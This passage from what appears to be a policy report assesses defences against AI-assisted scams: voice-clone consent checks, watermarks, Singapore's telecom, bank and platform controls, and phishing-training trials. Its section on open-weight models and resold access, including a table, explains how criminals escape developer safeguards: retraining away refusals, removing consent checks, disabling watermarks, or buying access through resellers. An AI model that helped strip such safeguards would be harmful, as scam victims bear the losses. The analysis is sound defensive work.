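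The check is also a small burden on honest customers, since an actor or podcaster can read a sentence in under a minute. People who have already lost their voices can't pass it, such as the young patient whose speech one of OpenAI's partners restored from a school recording. They need another route, perhaps through a clinic that confirms the request, and the service has to guard that route as carefully as a bank guards account recovery.

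The 2025 test is still a useful model for auditors because it was simple. A tester can take public audio of a consenting colleague, try to clone the voice without the colleague's help, and record how far each product lets the attempt proceed. Products change quickly, so a company's result from March 2025 is weak evidence of its current safeguards.

### Watermarks and signed records

A developer can also mark what its model produces. A watermark is a pattern within the content, such as faint changes to a sound wave that listeners do not notice but a detector can find. A signed provenance record, such as a C2PA content credential, accompanies the file instead. The developer's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a private key, so others can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. A platform, phone network or bank can read either signal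 automatically, so the measure stays at grade 0, unlike a label shown to people.

For text, one method adjusts the choice of words. Before each word, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two random halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. In ordinary writing, about half the words come from the favoured half. The detector counts the favoured words in a message of *n* words and calculates

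z = (favoured words − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Suppose the watermark raises the favoured share to 70%. A 200-word email would then typically score 5.7, which unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in ten million messages. A 25-word text message would typically score only 2.0, which about one unmarked message in 50 would reach by chance. Scam messages are often short, and paraphrasing or translation weakens the pattern further.

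Even a perfect text watermark would show only that a model wrote the message, and many honest firms write with AI. Suppose one message in 1,000 is a scam, and that 90% of scams and 30% of honest messages carry a watermark. A filter that blocked every watermarked message would stop about 333 honest ones for each scam it caught. These numbers are invented, but the ratio will get worse as honest use of AI grows.

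Watermarks are more useful for voices. Few people call their family through a voice-cloning service, so a watermark in a call from a supposed daughter is good reason for suspicion. A phone network that blocked every watermarked call would need a way to recognise and exempt people who speak with a synthetic voice because of an illness. It would also need a watermark that survives phone-call compression. Signed records are of little use here because a live call has no file to carry them and, as Ho and colleagues noted, re-encoding a recorded clip can strip them out.

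A watermark can also help the developer investigate. If it identifies the account that made a clip, a bank or police force that obtains the recording can ask the developer who holds the account. OpenAI gave tracing as its reason for watermarking Voice Engine's output in 2024. Missed clips matter less for tracing than for blocking, since one recording may be enough to close an account behind many calls. But most victims of a live call have no recording to hand over.

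A bank or platform can learn almost nothing from a missing mark, because the voice may belong to a real person or come from a tool that adds no mark. A bank that treated unmarked audio as genuine would be worse off than one with no detector.

### Open-weight models and resold access

All these safeguards work only if the criminal uses a service that applies them. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. The statement concerns hacking, but scammers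 can also use open models and illegal resellers, and the studio behind the dating apps obtained Claude through resellers.

When criminals buy resold access to a model, their requests still run on the developer's computers, so the developer's refusals and classifiers still apply. The developer can also look for resellers and ban them, though a reseller's account mixes the requests of many buyers and hides who they are. An open-weight model runs on the criminal's own machine or a rented one, where the developer can't see how it is used.

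| Safeguard | With resold access | With a downloaded open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Still applies | Present at first, but whoever runs the model can train it away |
| Classifiers | Still apply | Absent unless whoever runs the model adds them |
| Monitoring and bans | Harder, because buyers share accounts | Impossible |
| Customer checks | Identify the reseller at best | Impossible |
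| Consent check for cloning | Still applies | Easy to remove |
| Watermark | Still present, but traces only to the reseller | Usually possible to switch off |

Safeguards on hosted models still have some value. The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI all used ChatGPT, although open-weight models were already available. Convenience evidently matters to criminals too, and switching models takes some time and skill. But stricter safeguards would give them more reason to switch. They are likely to do so most for written scams, because a weaker model can write a polite message in good English.

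### Voice tools compared with text models

Safeguards on narrow tools are better suited to preventing fraud than refusals by general text models. A voice-cloning developer can confirm that the speaker agreed before it makes the clone, which delays honest customers by about a minute. A text model would have to work out whether the sender means to deceive the recipient, and the request often contains nothing that shows this. The same reasoning favours refusing requests for forged identity documents and checking the customers of tools that imitate real people.

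For general text models, monitoring whole accounts is a better use of effort than making the model more likely to refuse individual messages. Monitoring works best when platforms and banks share what they see with developers, as WhatsApp did. Refusing openly fraudulent requests is still worthwhile, since it barely inconveniences honest customers and deters the laziest criminals.

The better safeguards, those on voice cloning, cover the smaller part of the problem. Free cloning tools were good enough to fool a government agency's voice check in 2023, so consent checks at the commercial services cannot stop a determined criminal. Voice cloning is also most useful for impersonation, while the recent growth in British APP losses came from other scams, which criminals can run largely in writing. Heiding and Lermen want the law to require AI companies to monitor for misuse, and possibly to make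 them liable for losses when their safeguards are inadequate. Such a rule would be easiest to enforce where an auditor can test the safeguard directly, as Consumer Reports did with voice cloning. For written scams, a developer's safeguards can make the criminals' work harder, but most attempts have to be blocked where the message arrives or the money leaves.

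## Automatic blocks and delays run by telecoms firms, platforms and banks

Phone companies can block a scam call without knowing whether the voice is real, and banks can hold a payment without knowing who wrote the messages that led to it. Singapore is a good place to study these measures because its firms and authorities have introduced many of them and publish detailed figures. The Singapore Police Force counted 51,501 scam cases in 2024 and 37,308 in 2025, and losses fell from S$1,112 million to S$913 million. Its *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that cases fell by 14.4% and losses by 17.9% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. These figures cover scams with and without AI, and they cannot show on their own which measures worked because many overlapped.

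### Phone calls

Calls from abroad enter a country through an international gateway, so operators can identify them as foreign even when they display a local number. Singapore's telecoms regulator describes several blocks that use information available to operators (IMDA, 2022). Since 2019, operators have blocked calls that display commonly forged numbers, such as those of the emergency services. Since 2020, they have also used pattern recognition to block automated calls. In 2022, they were adding a default block on overseas calls with forged local numbers. All of these score 0 on the vigilance scale because blocked calls never reach the target.

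Networks blocked nearly 390 million potential scam calls in 2023, about 260 million in 2025 and 70 million in the first half of 2026, according to ScamShield's *Whole of Government Efforts*, a page on the government's anti-scam site. The fall could mean that scammers were making fewer calls or had learned to get past the blocks. The first explanation seems more likely, because cases of scams that began with a phone call also fell, by 18.7% in 2025 and by 49.1% in the first half of 2026.

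Some criminals switched to local SIM cards, which mules and shell companies obtained for them. These cards have genuine numbers, so a block on forged numbers doesn't stop them. The police cut off more than 105,000 scam-related lines in 2025, over twice as many as in 2024. In February 2026, the regulator limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards across all networks.

Caller authentication has the same weakness. American phone companies attach a digital signature to many calls, which the recipient's network uses to check whether the caller is entitled to use the number. A scammer calling from his own SIM card can pass that check.

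Singapore is also trying to make genuine callers easier to recognise. Major banks now send a notification through their app when they ring a customer. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Anti-scam efforts by MDDI* (2026) gives 2 November 2026 as the start date for a police pilot of a common prefix for government calls. Against an impostor, these measures help only if the person called notices, during an alarming call, that the notification or prefix is missing, so they get a 4.

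### The registry of text-message senders

A company that texts its customers can display a name instead of a number. Before Singapore had a registry, a criminal could use a bank's name too. The registry works like this:

1. An organisation registers the names it uses, and proves who it is with its official business number.
2. Aggregators, the firms that pass bulk texts to the phone networks, compare the name on each message with the registry.
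3. If someone else is using a registered name, they block the message.

The full registry opened in March 2022 as a voluntary scheme, and more than 120 organisations had joined by August. Criminals could still use names that nobody had registered. From 31 January 2023, all organisations that send texts under a name had to register. The regulator, IMDA, had proposed blocking unregistered names by default, but it announced that texts from those names would instead arrive with the label "Likely-SCAM". This changed the measure from grade 0 to grade 3.

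IMDA also reports that text-message scams fell by 64% between the last quarter of 2021 and the second quarter of 2022. But the starting quarter was unusually high because it included the start of the wave of fake texts that hit OCBC's customers. Compared with an average quarter of 2021, the fall was only about a tenth, from about 600 text scams to about 540. These are rough estimates, made by applying text messages' share of scam reports (about 10% in 2021 and 8% in the second quarter of 2022) to the police totals. If the 64% is also right, nearly two-thirds of 2021's text scams must have come in its last three months.

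The registry may have helped to end that wave, but so may the banks. Besides removing links and delaying new tokens, as described earlier, they had to introduce safeguards such as a cooling-off period for changes to contact details, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster digital banking security*. Comparing the two dates therefore attributes any effect of the banks' measures to the registry.

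The later figure is a little more persuasive, because the OCBC wave was long over by the time registration became compulsory. ScamShield reports that scam texts fell by 70% in the first three months after that change. However, this figure counts messages, not victims, and scammers who give up texting may switch to other methods.

Some criminals moved to channels outside the registry, which covers only ordinary texts. Apple's iMessage and Google Messages can also carry messages over the internet and show them alongside ordinary texts. By November 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), police had seen more than 120 cases in which criminals used these services to impersonate SingPost, the postal company, whose name the registry protects. The police ordered both companies to block or filter accounts that imitate government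 agencies, and to hide unknown senders' profile names or make them less prominent than the phone numbers. The blocking rule did not cover accounts imitating private firms, and criminals were still posing as couriers on iMessage in the first half of 2026. This is clear evidence of displacement, though the SingPost cases are few beside the 6,264 phishing cases of 2025.

### Advertisements, accounts and websites

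A platform can require advertisers to prove who they are before it shows their advertisements. Like AI developers' identity checks, this makes it harder for banned advertisers to return. In Singapore, Meta checks government-issued identification for all Facebook advertisers and for some Facebook pages it considers risky. The Singapore Police Force links these checks to a fall of about 38% in Facebook scam cases between July and September 2025, compared with the same months of 2024.

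That fall is hard to attribute to the checks, because cases on Telegram, which Meta does not own, also fell by 44.7% over the whole year. Scam cases on TikTok rose by 37.8%, perhaps because some scammers moved there from Facebook. Based on the police percentages, TikTok gained roughly 750 cases while Facebook lost about 3,600, so even if every extra TikTok case came from Facebook, the move would have offset only about a fifth of the fall.

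Other rules deal with what an advertisement shows. In September 2025 the police ordered Meta to use facial recognition against Facebook advertisements and accounts that impersonate senior officials, and to prioritise reports from Singapore users, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025). A second order in January 2026 extended the protection to other people at high risk of impersonation. Facial recognition suits deepfakes because it doesn't have to detect AI. A convincing fake of a minister matches his face as a real video would, and the platform then has to decide whether the advertiser may use his face. Codes of practice issued in August 2026 also require platforms to check that anyone advertising financial services has a licence.

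Marketplaces can protect buyers by holding each payment until the buyer confirms delivery. The police say that marketplaces that verify users and offer secure payment, such as Shopee and Lazada, have far fewer scams than Carousell and Facebook Marketplace. Carousell now offers such a payment system, but its scam cases rose by 17.1% in the first half of 2026. In one growing scam, sellers ask for a deposit or full payment for Pokémon cards that they promise to deliver months later. Buyers who pay by bank transfer lose the platform's protection.

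When a platform misses a scam, the authorities can block the website it leads to. In *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill*, Goh (2026), a Singapore minister, told parliament that police had issued more than 70,000 blocking orders that year and received only six requests to reconsider. He presented this as a sign of accuracy, but it is weak evidence because a small foreign business might never discover that Singapore had blocked its site. On Android phones, Google automatically blocks the installation of apps that seek sensitive permissions and look malicious. By August 2026 it had blocked 3.34 million installation attempts on 774,000 devices in Singapore, but nobody knows how many would have led to a theft.

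### Risk scores and payment holds

Before a bank sends a payment, its software can score how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. The score might depend on whether the payee is new, whether the amount is unusual for the customer, whether she is using a new phone, and what the bank knows about the receiving account. If the score is above a threshold, the bank can refuse the payment, hold it or contact her.

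Such software works best against a criminal who has broken into an account, because his device and habits differ from the customer's. But in the first half of 2026, 80.8% of reported scams in Singapore involved transfers that victims made themselves. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) says even sophisticated systems have difficulty telling such transfers from ordinary ones.

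The receiving account may reveal more, but it is often at another bank. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) is therefore testing AI models on data from five banks to see whether the banks can detect more scams together than each can alone.

Since 15 October 2025, Singapore's seven largest retail banks have also had to block or delay some digital transfers from personal accounts with at least S$50,000. Under the rule set out in the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (2025), if digital transfers would take out more than half the balance within 24 hours, the bank must reject the transfer that exceeds that limit and any that follow, or hold them for 24 hours. Customers cannot opt out, according to OCBC's *Shared Responsibility Framework*. In Britain, refund rules give banks another reason to hold transfers like these.

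Suppose a customer with S$80,000 sends S$30,000 in the morning and tries to send another S$15,000 in the afternoon. The bank stops the second transfer because it would bring the total above S$40,000, half her balance. If she instead sends S$39,000 one day, she has S$41,000 left and the rule no longer protects her the next day, though the bank's other checks still apply. The rule also doesn't cover cash withdrawals at a branch, so it would not have stopped Sharon Brightwell.

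The rule's grade depends on what the bank does with the transfer. If the bank rejects the transfer until staff have verified it, the rule is grade 2, because the customer only has to accept the stop. If the bank holds the transfer, which the banks call a "cognitive break", the money goes out automatically after 24 hours unless she cancels. The hold is grade 3 for a customer whose account has been broken into, because she may cancel as soon as she sees the notification. It is grade 4 for a customer who believes the scammer, like any hold that only gives her time to think. She can also ask the bank to release the money early, perhaps with an explanation the scammer gave her.

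The S$50,000 threshold excludes many accounts. The banks chose it partly because a lower one would cause too many false alarms, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025). The threshold excludes a smaller share of the money lost than of the cases. The median loss in the first half of 2026 was S$1,350, but the average was about S$24,400, so a small number of large losses made up most of the total.

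Even with that threshold, the rule delays honest customers. The Monetary Authority told parliament that a substantial number of flagged transactions are legitimate, but gave no rate. The banks advised customers to plan ahead for urgent payments such as share purchases. They exempt regular payments and bills, but customers can't approve a payee in advance. Fintech News Singapore reports that some customers complained in letters to a newspaper, one about a hold on a transfer to the writer's own account at another bank. The banks replied that they could not verify who owned the account.

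Banks could prevent many of those false alarms by checking account names with each other and exempting transfers to a customer's own accounts. But the exemption would also help the callers described earlier, who have the victim fund a cryptocurrency account in her own name, because banks would let the money through at the last point where they could have stopped it.

### Payee names

Singapore's payment service PayNow let retail customers choose a nickname until banks withdrew the option on 6 June 2026. Scammers had used nicknames to impersonate other people or organisations. A money mule can no longer appear under an invented name such as "Police Refunds", but the name display has the same limits as the payee name check graded earlier and also gets a 3.

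The police brief does not report how often customers pay despite a warning, which is the most useful thing to know about a name check. A regulator could ask banks how many customers see a mismatch, how many pay anyway, and how many of those payments turn out to be fraudulent. If many customers pay anyway, they may be ignoring real warnings or most of the warnings may be false, and the number of fraudulent payments would help to show which.

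### Defaults and choices

Singapore offers some protections by default and others only to customers who ask for them.

| Barrier | Must the customer choose it? | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Networks' blocks on scam calls | No | 70 million potential scam calls in the first half of 2026 |
| Block on all overseas calls | Yes | More than 1.3 million subscribers |
| Block on all overseas texts | Yes | 250,000 to 270,000 subscribers |
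| Hold or rejection when an account is emptied quickly | No, and she cannot opt out | Personal accounts of S$50,000 or more at seven banks |
| Money Lock | Yes | 589,000 customers and S$49 billion |

The block on overseas calls is optional because it stops calls from relatives as well as scammers. It suits only people who expect no calls from abroad. Where a barrier can't separate honest uses from fraudulent ones, letting people give up a service they don't need may be the best available compromise. Take-up of the overseas call and text blocks differs widely. Between early and mid-2026, the number of subscribers blocking overseas calls rose from 1.1 million to 1.3 million, while the number blocking overseas texts hardly changed.

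Money Lock lets customers set aside savings that nobody can transfer digitally. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore’s ‘Money Lock’ Safeguards S$3.2 Billion Across 38,000 Bank Accounts* (2024) reported about 38,000 customers in January 2024, two months after the launch. The total has since grown to 589,000, roughly one in ten of Singapore's six million people. That is impressive for an optional safeguard, but it leaves most people unprotected. As with any opt-in lock, how well it protects a customer who is being coached by a scammer depends on how easily she can lift it, and the police brief gives no figures on how often customers do so.

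The CPF Board, which runs Singapore's compulsory retirement savings scheme, lets members name up to two trusted people who receive copies of notifications about important transactions. Members set this up once and can then rely partly on the vigilance of someone the scammer has not deceived. The notifications do not stop a transaction, so the trusted person has to read them and act quickly.

### Freezing the receiving account

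Once the money has left the victim's account, banks and police can freeze the account that received it. They need to act quickly because scammers may pass the money through several accounts. Bank staff have worked alongside the police in Singapore's Anti-Scam Centre since 2019, so they can trace and freeze money without waiting for letters between institutions.

The police froze more than 15,000 bank accounts in 2025 and recovered S$140.5 million, or 15% of that year's losses. The share was 13% in 2024 and 24% in the first half of 2026. "Recovered" money is money the police froze before the scammers could move it on, and it has not necessarily been returned to the victims.

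Banks can also use one mule account to find others. In a trial, the police gave banks a list of accounts linked to scams, and for each one the banks found on average one more that nobody had reported. The police and banks also look for customers who are paying scammers and text those customers to alert them. In the first half of 2026 they alerted more than 9,180 victims, which the police say prevented S$99.5 million in losses. That total, nearly S$11,000 per victim, is based on an estimate of what the victims would otherwise have sent. These texts are grade 3 because the victim has to believe the police rather than the scammer.

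In September 2026 Goh put forward a bill that would let Singapore's police disable an account for up to 30 days, with one extension, if they suspect that someone will use it for a scam. The bill sets a lower threshold than existing law so that police can act before any victim has paid. It would presumably also catch more innocent people, including some scam victims who do not realise they are moving stolen money. Account holders could appeal and ask the police for money for daily expenses. Goh expects scammers to coach mules on how to win such appeals, just as they coach victims on what to tell their banks.

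Losing a bank account is a much greater burden than having a payment delayed. In 2025 the major banks offered nearly 8,300 limited accounts to people whose ordinary accounts had been closed. Goh said that from October 2026 local banks would offer a basic account to every citizen or permanent resident in that position, with few exceptions. A bank that freezes accounts on suspicion should plan for such customers from the start.

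### What the national figures can show

The fall in scams since 2024 coincided with new payment holds, orders to platforms, limits on SIM cards, public campaigns and, from the end of 2025, caning for scammers. The police say only that the fall "suggests cautiously" that these efforts have made scams harder to carry out. Scam numbers also change for other reasons, such as a raid on a scam compound abroad.

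The figures are more useful for checking whether scammers switched channels. The table uses police figures for how scammers first contacted victims, and the last category is the total minus the others.

| First contact | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 3,206 | 1,631 | −1,575 |
| Social media | 5,883 | 4,488 | −1,395 |
| Messaging apps | 4,731 | 4,636 | −95 |
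| Online shopping platforms | 1,857 | 1,890 | +33 |
| Everything else | 3,967 | 4,176 | +209 |
| Total | 19,644 | 16,821 | −2,823 |

If all the phone scammers had moved to other channels, those channels should have gained about 1,600 cases. The categories that grew gained only 242 in total. Some displacement may be hidden, because messaging scams might have fallen further without it, but most of the fall in phone scams is not matched by a rise in other categories. The police note that scammers are shifting from phone lines to online platforms. The online share of cases did rise, from 84.1% in 2025 to 89.0% in the first half of 2026, but largely because phone scams fell. The number of online cases probably fell too.

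The trends by type of scam are more worrying. Cases of scammers posing as government officials more than doubled in 2025, although overall cases fell by more than a quarter. Cases involving fake officials then fell by 23% in the first half of 2026, but e-commerce scams rose by 19.3% and impersonation on social media by 47.9%. Losses to business email compromise nearly tripled, from S$19.5 million to S$57.3 million. Without that category, total losses would have fallen by about 26% instead of 17.9%. The rule on emptied accounts protects only personal accounts, so criminals may have turned to companies. But business losses were already S$88.5 million in 2024, before the rule existed, and a few large thefts can change the total substantially.

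Criminals have also found ways to avoid bank transfers. In at least 131 cases in 2025, victims bought gold bars and handed them to scammers, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). Other victims have handed over cash, luxury watches or their bank cards and PINs. Rules about digital transfers can't stop these handovers, though staff at a bank or a gold dealer might.

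The rule on emptied accounts starts at S$50,000, so banks could get better evidence of its effect by comparing fraud losses just above and below that threshold, before and after October 2025. Customers with S$48,000 are probably much like those with S$52,000, and campaigns and police raids affect both groups. If losses fell only in the larger accounts, the rule would be the likely reason. The banks could also count false alarms and check whether losses rose just below the threshold.

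### When the victim does not believe it

Some people keep paying after their bank, their family and the police have all told them they are being defrauded. Since 1 July 2025, Singapore's Protection from Scams Act has let police restrict such a person's accounts. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. An officer must reasonably believe that the person will send or hand money to a scammer, or borrow for the scammer's benefit, and that an order is necessary to protect her. It is a last resort, after attempts to persuade her have failed.
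2. The police send the order to the seven largest retail banks, and to others if they suspect that the person will use an account there.
3. The banks stop her transfers, cash machine withdrawals and credit. She can ask the police for money for daily expenses and bills.
4. The order lasts up to 30 days. The police can extend it five times, for up to 30 days each, or lift it early.
5. She can appeal to the Commissioner of Police, but the order stays in force in the meantime.

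Unlike the customer under a 24-hour hold, she cannot end the restriction by insisting that the payment is genuine. A later section discusses whether the state should have this power over a competent adult.

The police have rarely used this power. They had issued 18 orders by 30 June 2026, about one for every 1,900 scam cases reported in the Act's first year. One concerned a 75-year-old woman who believed she was helping Elon Musk save his business. Mothership (2026) reports that she had lost around S$600,000 over three or four years, and that the scam ended only when the police issued the order. The power can evidently stop payments that persuasion cannot, but this order came too late to save most of the money she had sent.

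The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (2026) reports that by mid-February 2026, the police had lifted one of the first 12 orders because the person no longer seemed at risk, and nine were still in force. The police had approved requests from ten of the 12 people for money for daily expenses. A member of parliament asked about gentler restrictions, such as a spending limit, which would spare people from applying for each withdrawal. The ministry replied that these would require major changes to the banks' systems and that it would not prioritise them.

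The orders also leave gaps. During the debate on the original bill, another member asked whether the orders should cover cryptocurrency exchanges, remittance companies and e-wallets. In *Second Reading of the Protection From Scams Bill*, Sun (2025) acknowledged the risk but said the government would start with banks. Someone determined to pay could also use cash at home or borrow from a friend.

An order therefore mainly gives the police and the family more time to change the person's mind. The police can use that time to gather evidence, bring in relatives or persuade the person to lock their savings. For two of the first 12 people, the order had already ended after the maximum of five extensions.

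## Procedures, training, warnings and the ability to spot fakes

When a fraud gets past every block and hold, the outcome depends on what the target, her colleagues or her family do. They can sometimes stop it without judging whether a voice or a message is genuine. For example, a clerk who rings a supplier on the number already in the firm's records will discover a false invoice even if the email it came in was flawless.

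### Call-backs, second approvers and the Arup theft

A company can build a call-back into its payments like this:

1. The clerk takes the phone number from a record that predates the request, such as the staff directory or the original contract. She ignores any number in the request itself.
2. She rings the person who supposedly sent the request and reads back the amount and the account number.
3. She logs the call, and the payment software releases the money only after she has done so.

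She has to place the call herself because criminals can fake the number shown on an incoming call. Without the third step, the call-back is only a handbook rule and gets a 3 on the vigilance scale. Adding that step lowers the grade to 2 because she then mainly has to accept being stopped, although she could still log a call she never made.

In January 2024, Hong Kong police received a report of a theft that a call to head office would have prevented. Fortune (2024) names the victim as the engineering firm Arup. According to the Hong Kong Government's *Combating frauds involving deepfake* (2024), an employee in the Hong Kong office received an email in the name of the chief financial officer at the British head office, inviting him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. He was suspicious at first, but put his doubts aside after the conference. Police believe the criminals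 had prerecorded the whole meeting using public videos of the chief financial officer, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The impostor ended the meeting on a pretext and sent further instructions by instant message. Within a week, the employee had made 15 transfers to five local accounts, worth HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) in total. He discovered the fraud when he checked with head office.

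If he had made that check before the first transfer, the company would have lost nothing. Checking after the first transfer would probably still have saved most of the money, since the average transfer was about HK$13 million. He was vigilant enough to suspect the email, but he settled his doubts through a video call that the criminals had arranged. A call-back uses a channel the criminals did not choose, and it works whether or not the clerk has doubts.

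Two-person approval might have failed. According to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*, the criminals had also instructed other employees to attend the meeting, and contacted Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls. A second approver from among those employees might well have confirmed the payments in good faith, unless he had to call head office first.

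The meeting was a recording, so almost any direct question would also have exposed it. Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test the caller through the conversation. But the employee would have had to become suspicious again during the meeting and challenge someone who looked like a senior executive, so this advice gets a 4. It also works less well against criminals who can alter their face and voice live.

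The evidence that these procedures work is thin, consisting mostly of individual cases and the reasoning behind the checks. There seem to be no controlled trials of how much money call-backs or second approvers save. Individual cases are a poor guide because a fraud prevented by a phone call seldom makes the news. Deepfake thefts were also too rare in Hong Kong to show up in statistics. Police there had received three reports of deepfake fraud by the end of May 2024, including one about a loan scheme that used swapped faces.

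An employer could gather better evidence fairly cheaply by sending its accounts staff realistic but fake requests to change a supplier's bank details. It could then compare how many get as far as payment in offices where the software enforces the call-back and in offices that only have the rule. The call log would also show how many real frauds the calls uncovered.

A company can also make fakes easier to notice. The NCSC recommends that organisations review the processes that criminals could mimic. If head office sometimes orders secret, urgent payments over a video call, a fake order looks normal. A firm that never does this, and tells its staff so, gives them a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on how the caller looks or sounds.

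### Family passwords

Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* suggests asking relatives for a passcode, as an email login page does. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* says this can stop AI scams "in their tracks", which goes far beyond what the evidence supports.

The most relevant experiment is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which involved seven pairs of relatives or friends. One member of each pair lent their voice for cloning, and the other received a scam call in that voice from what appeared to be a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive. Just after experiencing the call, participants could see no immediate defence except an agreed codeword, but nobody tested whether one would have protected them.

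The Florida case shows another problem with family passwords, besides the need to think of them during such a call. The crying voice soon gave way to a supposed attorney, whom nobody would expect to know a family password. Sharon Brightwell could have called her daughter's phone instead, but the voice had said that the police had it.

The target could still have checked this story by ringing the daughter's workplace or another relative. A family might therefore do better to agree that nobody sends money after an emergency call until they have spoken to a second relative. This domestic version of two-person approval still gets a 4, since no software enforces it and the target has to remember it on her own, but it doesn't depend on who is speaking or on whether anyone remembers a word from years ago. A password costs nothing and is worth having as well.

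### What phishing training achieves

The evidence on training is much better because employers can measure its effect with simulated phishing emails. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial at UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation. The organisation randomly assigned more than 19,500 employees to five groups and sent each of them a fake phishing email, drawn from ten versions, every month for eight months. In four of the groups, anyone who clicked the link saw a static or interactive training page with either general tips or tips about that email. In the control group, they saw only an error message that did not mention phishing.

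Employees in the training groups clicked only 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The odds ratio was 0.905 (0.863–0.950), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of email mattered much more, as the table shows for six of the ten emails.

| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, range of the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
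| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for staff benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training helped most against the fake login notice, which fooled few people anyway, and had no measurable effect against the most successful email. An attacker who needs only one click can also keep trying. If training lowers each employee's chance of clicking from 10% to 8.3%, and employees act independently, the chance that at least one of ten clicks falls from 65% to 58%. With 50 employees, it falls from 99.5% to 98.7%. In the trial, 9.7% of employees clicked in the first month, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

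One reason for the small effect is that few staff studied the material. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who received one but didn't finish it. But staff chose whether to finish, so the difference may reflect the kind of people who did. Ho, Mirian and colleagues think the exercise itself probably taught them something, because employees who completed the static page did no better later. However, completing the interactive version meant answering every question, while the static page needed only a click at the bottom, so the interactive version may have picked out more careful people.

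The organisation also required an annual security course with videos and quizzes. Employees who had taken it in the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This suggests that the course has no lasting benefit, or even a short-term one that fades over the year, though the comparison can't show how people who had never taken such a course would behave.

Other randomised studies also found a small benefit at best. According to Ho, Mirian and colleagues, Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organisation for 15 months and found that those who received training failed more often than those who received none. A smaller follow-up found a slight benefit, but employees who received only an email warning them of the consequences of failing another test did just as well, so the reminder may have mattered more than the training. An earlier trial by Caputo and colleagues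 found no significant difference after three rounds.

### Why other studies find large effects

Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, report a far better result. They sent over 13,000 simulated phishing emails to more than 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries of a European company over 12 months. The share of successful attacks halved within six months. Training was compulsory, and anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before returning to normal work, which could well be more effective than showing them a page that people close after a few seconds.

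But everyone who failed received the training, and the study describes no untrained group, so other changes could explain the drop in the rate. The emails may have become easier to spot. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%. A request to update personal information for the HR department fooled 10.8% of recipients, while a notice about a file on Google Drive fooled 1.8%. If emails like the HR request had been common in January and emails like the Google Drive notice in June, the rate would have dropped sharply even if no one had learned anything. Staff also joined and left, many were on holiday in July and August, and people may have learned to expect a test each month. All of this would have affected a control group too, so comparing the two groups would have shown what the training added.

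Most employers give training only to people who click on a test, which can make the same course look excellent or harmful, depending on the comparison. Suppose that 1,000 employees each have a 10% chance of clicking on any test and that training is useless. In January, about 100 click and receive training. In February, about ten of those 100 click. An analyst who follows only the trained group will see clicks fall by 90%, entirely by chance.

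Comparing employees who clicked on a test email with colleagues who did not causes the opposite mistake. It can make the training seem harmful, because some people are more likely to click than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns at an American university between 2016 and 2020, with 19,341 employees and 192,840 emails. Employees who had clicked on one test, and so had seen the training page, clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not clicked.

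After Hydari and colleagues adjusted for each employee's earlier behaviour and for stable differences between people, between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points of the 11-point gap remained, so much of the gap probably reflected differences between employees. The remainder is still hard to interpret because every click led to a training page, and no one can tell from the records what effect a click without training would have had.

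Results differed from page to page. The tendency to click again largely disappeared after pages that appealed to emotion, gave a simple rule of thumb or urged employees to report suspicious messages, but it increased slightly after pages that marked up the warning signs in the email. Employees who engaged with a page were more likely to click again than those who dismissed it, which the researchers take as a sign that failing without consequences can embolden people. These comparisons come from 17 campaigns that also differed in other ways, so an employer should test these findings before redesigning its programme around them.

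The most useful next study would combine a compulsory course, like the European company's, with an untrained control group, like San Diego's. Until someone runs it, an employer can test its own training by withholding it from a random fifth of staff for a year. Given the results so far, this would expose them to little extra risk. The employer should also count reported attacks and actual losses, since training may change behaviour without reducing harm, as in workplace safety.

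### When one employee warns the rest

When an employee reports a suspicious email, the security team can delete it from every inbox and block the sender. This protects colleagues who would never have noticed anything wrong. For those who had not yet opened the email, the protection is grade 0, because it relies on somebody else's vigilance.

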